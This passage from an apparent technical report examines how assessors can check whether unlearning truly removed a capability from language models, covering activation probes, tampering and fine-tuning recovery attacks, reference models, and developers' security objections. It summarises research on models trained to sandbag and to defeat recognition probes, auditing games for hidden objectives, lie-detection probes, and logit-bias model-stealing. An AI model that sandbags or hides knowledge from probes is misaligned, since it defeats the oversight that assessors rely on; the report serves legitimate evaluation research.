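Other ways of reading activations are less favourable to RMU. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* trained a separate decoder for each layer on 80 per cent of the forgotten questions and answers, then had it write free-form answers to the rest. On news articles, an NPO-treated model dated a party to 2004, but the decoder at an earlier layer gave the correct year, 2005. On hazardous biology, the decoders recovered substantially more from the RMU model than from the NPO one, although RMU had been the more effective unlearning method on multiple-choice questions. However, the decoders may learn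 a good deal from their own training, and the paper mainly compares their answers with each unlearned model's own answers. Without a reference model, it is hard to tell how much of the recovered text came from the unlearned model's memory.

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 models that had learned TOFU's fictitious authors and then unlearned some of them by one of eight methods. Their readout, J-Access, estimates how the later layers would transform a middle layer's activations and converts the result into words. It counts how often a word linked to the forgotten author appears among the top ten when the model does not output it. A score of 0 matches the reference model, and 1 matches the original model.

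In 85 per cent of the models, such words appeared more often than in the reference model. The median score was 0.88 for RMU and 0.00 for NPO. However, the main version of J-Access checks for the author's name, so a model that has lost the facts about an author could still score highly by linking the question to the right name. Song and colleagues found that models with higher scores recovered faster under fine-tuning, but the scores did not predict which facts would return. An assessor could therefore use J-Access to decide which models to test hardest, but not to confirm that a model has lost its knowledge of a particular compound such as tervane.

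| Check on RMU-treated models | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, Zephyr-7B (Jang and colleagues) | No meaningful knowledge | – |
| PIR, Gemma 2 9B (Dingeto) | 39% | 85% before RMU; 35% on unknown questions |
| Logit lens, Zephyr-7B (Łucki and colleagues) | 31.8% | 66.2% before RMU; 25% by chance |
| Trained decoders, Zephyr-7B (*Do LLMs Really Forget?*) | Substantial hazardous content | Almost none recovered by linear probes |
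| J-Access, TOFU models (Song and colleagues) | Median of 0.88 | 1 for the original; 0 for the reference |
| Fine-tuning on five examples, Zephyr-7B (Łucki and colleagues) | 62.4% | 64.4% before RMU |

An assessor who can read every activation but cannot train the model could pass an RMU-treated model that another assessor, with only a fine-tuning endpoint, would fail. The levels of access therefore can't be ranked so that each one provides all the evidence available from those below it. White-box access allows an assessor to both inspect activations and fine-tune the model, but the assessor still has to run both checks.

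Recovery tests can also miss capability that remains in a model. Dang and colleagues made one version of their model by pushing its activations towards a direction associated with truthfulness. Fine-tuning on five examples left its biology score at 25.3 per cent, which looks like successful removal, but deleting a small set of weights raised the score to 56.1 per cent. The fine-tuning had also cut the model's general knowledge score from 54.9 to 47.4 per cent, so it may have damaged the model instead of testing it.

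If PIR picks out the right colours for the manual's compounds at well above the rate for a reference model, the claim of absence fails, regardless of the recovery test's result.

### Models trained to defeat a probe

Dingeto also trained a version of Gemma 2 9B both to sandbag and to make its correct and wrong options look alike to PIR. With its trigger, the model still answered 71 per cent of questions correctly. Without the trigger, recognition was 0.34, compared with 0.31 for unknown questions. A more complex probe that combined several layers did no better. Training harder against PIR destroyed the model's ability to answer even with the trigger, but a developer could avoid this by stopping earlier.

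Song and colleagues saw something similar when they added J-Access to the unlearning objective. The scores fell because training had hidden the knowledge from the readout, and the models recovered more under fine-tuning than before.

A developer could cause this problem without meaning to deceive anyone. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* proposes an unlearning method, PARS, that repeatedly trains probes to read the forgotten text and then trains the model to defeat them. On news articles, PARS resisted fine-tuning better than NPO. Overlap with the original text afterwards was 26.8 per cent for PARS and 41.5 per cent for NPO. On TOFU, the two methods tied at 20.4 per cent. PARS may therefore remove more in some cases, but a probe that finds nothing in a PARS model is weak evidence of removal, because the developer trained the model to defeat probes. The assessor should ask whether any probes were used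 in training and, if so, use a different kind of readout.

### Detecting lies, and what extra access adds

PIR tests which answer a model recognises. Some other probes look for signs of dishonesty, which might help to identify sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues report that the blue team in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game trained probes to distinguish a model told to play an honest character from one told to play a dishonest character. The probes gave high scores on many tests to Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models. But habits such as using double negatives and repeating the answer options also raised the scores, and the probes failed to detect the other sandbagger, Oak. One honest model looked suspicious only because the team had compared it with too small a sample of ordinary conversations. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on the correct result for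 Cedar.

Developers may offer more queries instead of more access, or refuse both. In one outside investigation at OpenAI, the researchers could not query the main model involved. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far an auditor can make up for missing access with more data or a larger probe. One of their tasks was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes on transcripts in which the models either answered truthfully or lied on instruction. They gave the probes the reply, then added a summary of its log-probabilities, then hidden layers from the output inwards.

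The first hidden layer they added, the one nearest the output, raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts helped, but did not make up for having no hidden layer:

| Transcripts | AUROC without hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Mistral was an exception to the general pattern because it kept gaining from deeper layers and extra data could replace hidden layers.

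These scores are for the kind of lie in the training data. On new kinds, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a harmful question, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For one kind, it was no better than chance on Llama and Mistral. Training on more transcripts often lowered the scores on new kinds of lies, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the lies in the training data.

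The value of access also depended on the task. When Goyal and colleagues estimated whether small classifiers treated two groups equally, more data and larger probes helped more than access. A third task was to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The prediction alone gave an AUROC of about 0.50. Adding the middle layer improved this by almost nothing, and then adding the layer nearest the input improved it by 0.05. This gain could matter to an assessor who has to rely on the developer's staff to run queries, although the models in this task were tiny classifiers with five inputs.

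None of these tasks measures capability removal. Unlearning can make the right answer about tervane improbable, so that the model gives a wrong one without doing anything a lie detector would flag as lying. The figures show that access, data and compute can partly replace one another, but not how many layers or queries a removal check needs.

### What to ask for

The assessor should ask for activations from every layer. In Gemma 2 9B, PIR's accuracy started near the level for unknown questions, rose to 0.85 at layer 24 of 43, and fell back in the late layers. PIR would therefore detect little in the layer nearest the output, though a developer might cite Goyal and colleagues to justify sharing only that layer. If the developer will share only a few layers, the assessor should choose several from the middle, the last one, and those on either side of any layer that the unlearning targeted.

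With so many layers, one layer may score well by luck, so the assessor should choose the layer using questions that are not in the final test. When Dingeto corrected for this, accuracy after RMU fell from 0.39 to 0.30.

For multiple-choice questions, the best position for reading activations is the last token of each option. Accuracy there was 0.85, compared with 0.79 for an average over the option's tokens and 0.53 for the first token, probably because the model has processed the whole option only by the last token. For free-form replies, the assessor can ask for an average over all the reply's tokens, which Goyal and colleagues used.

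Finding the recognition direction takes few questions. Ten known questions gave an accuracy of 0.82, and 160 did no better. The test needs many more. At an accuracy of about 35 per cent, 100 questions give a standard error of nearly 5 points, too large to distinguish 39 per cent from 35. Using all 500 compounds in the manual reduces the standard error to about 2 points. For a model the size of Gemma 2 9B, the last-token activations for 500 four-option questions at 43 layers come to about 300 million numbers, or roughly 600 megabytes. Each reworded version of the questions, such as one with filler text, adds the same amount.

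The request should also cover two other models. The first is the checkpoint from before the unlearning, which PIR needs because its detector finds *w* in that checkpoint and then applies it to the current model. The assessor can also use this checkpoint to confirm that PIR detects the manual's answers when a model definitely contains them. The second is a reference model, which supplies the null.

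A developer may offer activations or a fine-tuning endpoint, but not both. The assessor should choose the endpoint to test the claim that training does not bring the manual back.

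## Checks that need full weights, earlier checkpoints or training records

An assessor who controls the weights can both fine-tune the model and read its activations, even if the weights stay on the developer's machines.

### What control of the weights adds

With full weights, an assessor avoids most of the ways a fine-tuning endpoint can falsely indicate that a capability has been removed. No screening step deletes examples from the training file, and nobody adds refusals to it. The assessor sets the learning rate and can repeat the recovery test as often as the computing budget allows.

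With the weights, the assessor can also choose the loss. A fine-tuning endpoint usually trains a model to imitate the answers supplied. The assessor could instead train the model to match the pre-unlearning checkpoint's activations on the manual. This directly targets the damage RMU does.

Some checks involve no training. The assessor can disturb the activations while the model is running, or delete some of the weights. Dang and colleagues brought back biology knowledge by deleting a small set of weights, after fine-tuning had failed to recover it. The assessor can also store the weights at lower precision or add random noise to them, both of which take little compute.

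Gradients also help guide the search for prompts. For each position in a prompt, the gradient estimates which replacement tokens would most raise the probability of the right answer. A program tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats. However, a prompt tuned on the tervane question alone may force out the word "violet" even from a model that had never seen the manual. The assessor should therefore look for one prompt that works on all 400 training compounds, then try it on the other 100.

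### How well unlearning survives tampering

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried most of these tools on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. They tried to remove the model's knowledge of hazardous biology with eight unlearning methods, saved eight checkpoints from each method, and added one model that other researchers had released. They ran 11 attacks on every version.

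Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Two of these used gradients, one searched for text to which the model assigns a high probability, one had another language model write the prompts, and one was written by hand. The other six tampered with the model by disturbing the input embeddings, disturbing a hidden layer, pruning 15 per cent of the weights, or fine-tuning in one of three ways. Two of the fine-tuning attacks used biology papers, one changing all the weights and the other only a small added set (LoRA). The third used LoRA on ordinary Wikipedia text.

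The table gives the percentage of WMDP's biology questions that the best checkpoint from each method answered correctly. The last column gives a conversation score out of 10.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient Difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
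| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| Representation Noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

Jang and colleagues tested the same eight methods with reworded questions, and only ELM failed that test. Tampering defeated seven of the eight. TAR withstood it, but left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

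Recovery was also fast, with a single training step on 64 examples raising the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The examples came from biology papers labelled harmless in the benchmark, so they are unlikely to have taught the model the answers. Che and colleagues say in their summary that retraining reversed the removal within 16 steps, although their list of settings includes some runs of 25 and 50 steps. The methods date from early 2025 or before, and some newer ones, such as the combination with MCU that Xiao and colleagues tested, have resisted retraining better.

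An assessor of a closed model may care more about prompts nobody has thought of yet. Che and colleagues used their five prompt attacks as stand-ins for such prompts. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two kinds of biology fine-tuning recovered at least as much capability as the best prompt attack. They then tried a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that only the co-authors affiliated with the institute knew about. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 models.

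If fine-tuning recovers almost nothing, prompts will probably recover little either, but weak recovery from prompts doesn't mean fine-tuning will also fail. With Representation Rerouting, tampering recovered 40 points and the best prompt attack only 2, so a developer could fairly object if an assessor used a fine-tuning result to fail its model on prompt resistance. Still, a low score under known prompts is not very reassuring. None of the five prompt attacks raised the ELM model's score above 38 per cent, while Jang and colleagues' filler text raised the score of an ELM version of the same base model to 54.7 per cent.

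Models that were weak against the milder kinds of tampering (disturbed activations, pruning or Wikipedia fine-tuning) also tended to be weak against prompts. For the institute's private attack, this link was clear only with pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning. Tampering results on WMDP predicted little when Che and colleagues switched to the institute's own biology test. An assessor should therefore tamper with the model and measure the result on the task named in the claim, not on a substitute. The 65 models all descend from one base model, and mostly from eight training runs, so they are much weaker evidence than 65 independent models would be.

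*TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit that assessors can use instead of building tests from scratch. Its standard measures cover refusal and general ability, so assessors checking a removal claim would still have to supply questions about the removed material.

### What a second checkpoint adds

An assessor can use the checkpoint from just before the unlearning to confirm that the model once knew the manual. With the weights from both before and after the unlearning, the assessor can also subtract one set from the other and study what changed.

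Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do this one weight matrix at a time:

Δ*W* = *W*(after) − *W*(before) = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

The right-hand side splits the change into separate directions, largest first. The method keeps the top 20 for each matrix and records how closely the model's activations align with each direction *u* on ordinary conversations. If a prompt produces an alignment outside the usual range, it probably involves something that the training changed. The assessor needs no examples of the forgotten material to set this up.

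On three published models, the method flagged 91 per cent of replies about Harry Potter after unlearning of the novels, 95 per cent of replies to harmful requests after circuit-breaking, and 36 per cent of replies about hazardous biology and computer security after RMU. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary conversations. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) describes a similar comparison that identifies the concepts erased from an image generator, and estimates how many there are, without generating any images.

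For the manual, the assessor could ask about all 500 compounds and record which ones trigger the alarm. If no compound in a whole chapter triggers it, the unlearning may have missed that chapter, though this is weak evidence given RMU's detection rate. An alarm shows only that the developer changed how the model handles a topic. Zhong and Raghunathan partly restored the suppressed abilities of two of the three models by working on the same directions, so much of the knowledge remained even though the edit was clearly visible.

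Comparing the weights before and after erasure can also help explain the result of a recovery test. In experiments on simple networks, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) compares how the weights move during erasure with how they move during later fine-tuning on unrelated material. The fine-tuning consistently moved the weights back along the line of the erasure, more than random drift would explain. The same pattern in a large model would suggest that the fine-tuning was undoing the erasure rather than teaching the material again.

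*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) combines weight differences with activations to detect models stripped of their refusal training. Hurtado found that activations are specific to refusal but miss removal along several directions at once, which weight differences reveal. Both signals depend on a trusted earlier checkpoint, and they failed when the supplied "original" had already been stripped.

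### Checking the score before the model

*Deletion You Can Check*, by Gulati and Wunder, describes three access bands. The first covers the released model's outputs or losses, the second adds the earlier checkpoint, and the third adds weights and gradients.

They cover the deletion of training records, such as documents that a customer wants removed from a fine-tuned model, which is related to capability removal but different. A model could lose every trace of one copy of the manual and still answer questions about tervane because it was also trained on a review article. It could also assign unusually high probability to the manual's sentences but be unable to answer any questions about them.

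The second band was enough to identify which records had been deleted. The change in loss between the two checkpoints ranked deleted records above retained ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. Adding gradients changed the average by at most 0.0014, sometimes for the worse. This result doesn't show whether a capability would come back under training, so it doesn't establish that two checkpoints are as good as white-box access for verifying capability removal.

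Their rule that the auditor must first validate a score on a model retrained without the data does carry over to capabilities. Passing that check makes the score usable, but a model can still reach the right score by being wrecked. Gulati and Wunder therefore also measure how far the unlearning moved the model towards the retrained one:

(loss after unlearning − loss before) / (loss after retraining − loss before)

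Suppose the loss on the deleted manual is 1.2 before unlearning, 2.0 after it and 2.8 in the retrained model. Unlearning has then moved the loss half of the way to the retrained model's loss ((2.0 − 1.2)/(2.8 − 1.2) = 0.5), which just meets the minimum. On text the model should keep, this fraction must be no more than 0.2, and perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) may rise by at most 10 per cent.

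A single checkpoint has to pass every test, because averages over several runs can show a combination of results that no single model achieved. No configuration of the three unlearning methods passed every test on the benchmark where the membership score was valid. Four settings of a gradient ascent method brought the membership score close to chance, but they raised perplexity on retained text at least 12-fold.

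Routine updates can distort a comparison of checkpoints from before and after unlearning. Further training on 200 new records, with nothing deleted, moved the measure by 6 to 13 per cent of the full distance. The assessor should ask for checkpoints from immediately before and after the unlearning, with no other training in between.

### What training records add

Even full weights don't reveal which data produced them. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that a dataset containing a record and a different dataset without it can lead to practically the same weights. It concludes that nobody can prove unlearning from the weights alone. The developer also has to supply auditable evidence that it carried out a sound procedure.

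A search of the training records might turn up texts that the unlearning missed. It might also turn up examples that pair a strange string of characters with the manual's answers, which would be strong evidence of a hidden trigger.

Training records matter most when the developer says that the model never learned the capability. *Deep Ignorance* is the largest public test, in the literature on removal, of keeping a capability out of a model during training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with text on hazardous biology and some without it. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final stage with more scientific and instructional text.

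The filter worked in two stages. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology, and any document with at least two of the terms went to a small classifier, which either removed or kept it. More than 90 per cent of documents had fewer than two of the terms and needed no further review. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, between 8 and 10 per cent of the total.

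O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit-breaking. The filtered models did worse than the best circuit-broken models in one comparison, which used multiple-choice questions and an attack that disturbed hidden layers.

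Ten thousand steps is not an enormous number, since O'Brien and colleagues point out that anybody able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data is the likelier obstacle. The WMDP data and questions reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. It may also be possible to get more resistance than filtering provides, since Glarou and Jaggi got much more on a smaller model by actively suppressing medical text during training.

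The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. On 1,000 questions about biology papers, they did well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. Circuit-breaking made this harder, and combining it with filtering worked better than either alone. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract in the prompt.

How far these results extend is uncertain. The models were small, and the unfiltered one answered only about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, and they cite other work in which filtering did not make models reliably less toxic. The cyber abilities of Claude Opus 5 suggest that skills may be harder to filter out than facts.

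### Why absence needs both the data and a reference model

Even if the developer shows that it removed every copy of the manual before training, the assessor still has to test the model against a reference. Filters make mistakes, and other documents may contain enough to work out the answers.

A model without hazardous knowledge can still score surprisingly high on questions meant to test for it. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. When they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology to confuse them further, scores on the hazardous questions often went up. The researchers suspect the models had become better at exploiting clues in the questions.

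A reference model is also not enough without the training records. If the developer's filter missed a translation of the manual, the reference model has learned the manual too. It will score about as well as the unlearned model, and both will appear to lack knowledge of the manual. If the filter instead removed too much ordinary chemistry, the reference model will do badly for reasons unrelated to the manual, and the unlearned model will seem to retain more of the manual than it does. The assessor should check the reference model's training data for the manual and its performance on neighbouring topics.

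### Choosing a reference model

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, call a model trained from scratch without the material the ideal standard, but prohibitively expensive. A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so one of the models in *Deep Ignorance* needed about

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

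operations. That is about 16,000 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed, or just under $50,000 if an hour costs $3. A model with 100 times the weights and 30 times the text would cost 3,000 times as much, or more than $140 million. No developer is likely to spend that to settle one claim.

Cheaper references exist, and which one is suitable depends on when the material entered the training and what the claim is.

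| Reference | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining without the material | A second complete training run | Usually unaffordable for the largest models |
| Retraining from a checkpoint that predates the material | Only the later stages | Useless if the material was in the early data |
| Two small models, trained with and without the material | A small fraction of the full run | A larger model may work out more for itself |
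| A different model that happens not to know the material | Almost nothing | Differs in many other ways |
| Questions about invented facts, put to the model under test | Almost nothing | Invented facts may be harder to guess than real ones |

The second option can save a lot of computation. If a developer using the schedule in *Deep Ignorance* had introduced the manual only in the final stage, the developer would have to repeat 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, about 9 per cent. Gulati and Wunder had an even easier case because their records entered only through fine-tuning, and each retraining took 150 steps. They note that the auditor needs such runs to validate the test, not for every later deletion.

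With any of the first three, the reference model should have the same design, amount of training text and later training as the model under test. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the documents left after filtering so that their filtered models trained on 550 billion tokens, like the unfiltered one. A single reference may be unusually good or bad by chance, so two or three training runs are better if the developer can afford them.

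The last option needs no training. Peleg and colleagues compared ten models' activations on questions about Harry Potter with their activations on questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, whom none of the models could have learned about. They subtracted the activations for an anonymised version of each question, leaving mainly what the name contributed. In all ten models, the remaining differences pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter but were scattered for the fictitious authors. After unlearning, greater scatter was associated with less recovery from examples in the prompt, but the correlation was only about −0.5. For the manual, the assessor could invent another 100 compounds and see how the model behaves on questions whose answers it cannot have learned. This would provide a useful baseline for missing knowledge, but it wouldn't replace a reference model in a recovery test.

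### What auditing games add

The sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues was inspired by a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, in which teams looked for a hidden objective that the organisers had trained into a model. Teams with the weights and the training data found it, but a team with only API access did not. People often cite this result first when they argue for deeper access, but it comes from only a handful of teams. The successful teams also had both weights and data, so the game can't show which mattered more.

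It carries over only partly to capabilities. A hidden objective affects what a model does, so it may leave traces in ordinary replies and in the training data, whereas someone assessing a removal claim is looking for something the model no longer does. But this assessor knows exactly what to look for, and the teams did not. Tools for discovering an unknown problem are therefore less useful here, and tools for bringing back a known ability are more useful.

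A larger experiment also gives reason to doubt that deeper access automatically helps. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent with only black-box access, using a second model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue. Tools that read or changed activations helped on only some models, and one of these tools lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

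The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that agents often underused a tool or couldn't separate its signal from noise. A better investigator might do more with the same access. None of the tools retrained the model, which is the most useful thing to do with weights in a removal check. The sandbagging game is closer to verifying capability removal, and its blue team did a little better once it could train the models.

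### The limit that remains

Deeb and Roger also put their strict definition of removal in mathematical form. If *Y* is the answer to a question and *U*(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, then removal is complete only when

*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing helps in predicting another. Somebody with the weights would then be no better placed to guess tervane's colour than somebody without them. But the definition covers all the ways training might have gone, including runs on a manual in which tervane turns green. The assessor has one set of weights from one run, and can only try particular methods of getting the answer out. When a method fails, the answer may still be there for another.

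Even a modest recovery budget allows far more training files, settings and edits than anyone could try. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get out of their filtered models.

There is some evidence that an assessor who uses a few attacks of very different kinds may learn most of what a larger set would show. Che and colleagues analysed how much each of their 11 attacks recovered from each model, and found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation. The fine-tuning attacks differed a good deal even from one another, however, so the assessor should run several of them. The analysis covers only attacks that existed in early 2025.

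## Developers' security and commercial objections

The checks that best test a removal claim require access that developers are reluctant to give. Goyal and colleagues attribute this reluctance to concerns about trade secrets and privacy. Developers also worry about theft, misuse and delayed releases.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, published a report on third-party assessments in August 2025. The Forum says that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but do not replace it. It recommends that developers protect their weights and training data, and that assessors receive only the minimum information necessary and show that they can handle sensitive material before they get any. It adds that thorough replication takes a lot of time and computing, and that few organisations can yet do this work securely and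 well.

However, the minimum access needed to verify a claim is not always small. Testing a claim of training resistance, for example, requires at least a fine-tuning endpoint. One reason for such tests, according to the Forum's report, is that training a model to behave well often changes it only shallowly and leaves harmful capabilities accessible.

### Handing over a copy or running a test

Giving an assessor the weights carries the greatest risk of theft. A thief could permanently keep a model that was very expensive to train, and the assessor's network may be easier to break into than the developer's. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the example of Meta's LLaMA. Meta distributed the model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full weights ended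 up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

These are strong arguments against giving an assessor a copy of the model, but every check described so far can run on the developer's machines, through a restricted interface or in a guarded room. Charnock and colleagues agree that the risks fall when the weights stay on the developer's servers.

An intruder might still use the assessor's account to reach and steal the weights. The developer can reduce this risk by capping how much data leaves the site. At 16 bits per weight, Gemma 2 9B takes up about 18 gigabytes, roughly 30 times as much as the activations for all 500 questions about the manual, so a cap could allow the activations out while blocking a full copy of the weights.

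The other objections concern what the assessor might learn or do, so keeping the weights in place does not answer them.

| Objection | Access at which it begins | Does it survive if the weights stay put? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | White-box, with a copy | Only in part |
| Working out the model's design | Grey-box: log-probabilities | Yes, but a narrow interface reveals very little |
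| Copying the model through its answers | Black-box: an ordinary account | Yes, but customers can already do this |
| Misuse of a less restricted version | Black-box: a helpful-only model | Yes |
| Leaks of hazardous findings | Black-box | Yes |
| Trade secrets reaching a rival | Outside-the-box: training records and methods | Yes |
| Staff time and delays | Any special access | Yes, and a secure site adds to the work |

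### Working out a model's design from log-probabilities

Developers usually keep a model's size and architecture secret, and log-probabilities can reveal some of this information. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this on models that OpenAI was selling at the time.

Their method exploits the model's last step, which multiplies a list of activations by a fixed matrix to produce the logits. The length of the list is the model's width. If a model had a width of only two, with activations *a* and *b*, then for every prompt

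logits = *a* × (first column of the matrix) + *b* × (second column)

If a model had only two columns, every set of logits would be a mixture of them, so once an outsider had collected two independent sets, any third would be a combination of those two. Real models have thousands of columns, so the outsider keeps collecting logits until new prompts produce only combinations of earlier sets. The number of independent sets is the model's width. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the count stopped at the correct figure of 2,048.

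OpenAI's interface showed log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its "logit bias" setting let users add a number to any token's logit. Suppose "violet" has a logit of 9 and "teal", far down the list, has a logit of 2. Adding 20 to "teal" moves it to the top, with a log-probability 13 higher than that of "violet". Subtracting the 20 shows that the original logit of "teal" is 7 below that of "violet". By repeating this for the whole vocabulary, the user recovers every logit relative to "violet".

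Carlini and colleagues recovered the final matrix of two small models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12, though not the coordinates the models used internally. They also found the exact width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for about $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed both widths. They estimated that extracting those models' final matrices would cost up to $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so, to protect the weights. The final matrix is only a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

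Most commercial interfaces have since become much more restrictive. They now show only the log-probability of the token the model produced and no longer offer logit bias, according to Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. Ellis and colleagues could still roughly estimate a model's width, depth and total size by sampling the same prompts many times and timing the replies. Across 32 open models, their estimates of width were off by 23 per cent on average. With an accurate width, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53 per cent for models with at least three billion weights. The attack needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost over $200,000 if the price were $1 per million tokens.

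The same restrictions hinder assessors, who need log-probabilities for the answer options as well as for the words the model wrote. The public cannot get those for the answer options, but an assessor can request very little data. An attacker using Carlini and colleagues' method to find a width of 4,096 needs logits for at least that many tokens on at least that many prompts, or nearly 17 million numbers. An assessor who receives the log-probabilities of A, B, C and D on 500 questions gets 2,000 numbers. These cover only four tokens, so they can never reveal more than four independent columns, whatever the model's width.

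The objection is stronger against broader access. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that the full list of next-token probabilities contains all the information in the final activations, again apart from the choice of coordinates. An assessor who receives activations from every layer can learn the model's width and depth without an attack, by counting the activations in each layer and the number of layers. The developer can run the assessor's probe itself and return only the scores, or accept that a vetted assessor will learn the width and depth. Charnock and colleagues warn that gradients could also reveal weights, but Carlini and colleagues note that the known methods for this worked on small, simple networks and did not scale to commercial language models.

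### Copying a model by training on its answers

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without seeing its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This technique is called distillation. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) explains that developers may regard detailed outputs, including reasoning and token probabilities, as giving away intellectual property.

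US developers and officials say that Chinese companies are distilling US models on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of similar campaigns (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims,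 vows countermeasures*, 2026).

Even if all the accusations are true, they are weak evidence against giving assessors access. The agencies describe ordinary routes: commercial interfaces, cloud providers, shared subscriptions and resellers that hide who the customer is. Anthropic found that fraudsters often exploited its programmes for security researchers, students and startups. That is a good reason to verify who an assessor is, but a known organisation under contract is much easier to hold responsible than someone using a false account.

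Developers might still want to withhold the model's raw reasoning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that this gives weak protection against distillation when the public can see summaries. A weak model can expand the summaries into plausible reasoning, and a model trained on the result and then with reinforcement learning improves about as much as one trained on the raw reasoning. The study ran the reinforcement learning only on small models, but the finding suggests that letting a vetted assessor read the raw reasoning adds little risk.

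An assessor who takes 200 replies to each of 500 questions collects 100,000 replies. That is less than 1 per cent of the total in Anthropic's report, but Anthropic counted only a little over 150,000 exchanges in DeepSeek's campaign, which weakens a defence based on the number of queries. A better defence is that the assessor's data would be of little use to a competitor. DeepSeek's prompts covered reasoning on a wide range of tasks, whereas the assessor would have 200 versions of each answer about one chemistry manual.

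The developer's defences against distillation could also spoil the test. Anthropic lists large volumes of repetitive prompts on a narrow subject as signs of distillation, and a removal check looks much the same. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect distillation. If a developer did this to an assessor, the model's knowledge of tervane might appear to have been removed when it had not been. The assessor should get written confirmation that these defences are off for its account.

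### Misuse of special versions and leaks of findings

A removal check uses versions of the model that can be more dangerous than the one on sale. These include the helpful-only model, the checkpoint from before the unlearning and, if the recovery test succeeds, a retrained model that has regained the capability. Anyone with a login to one of these could misuse it even if the weights never leave the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack.

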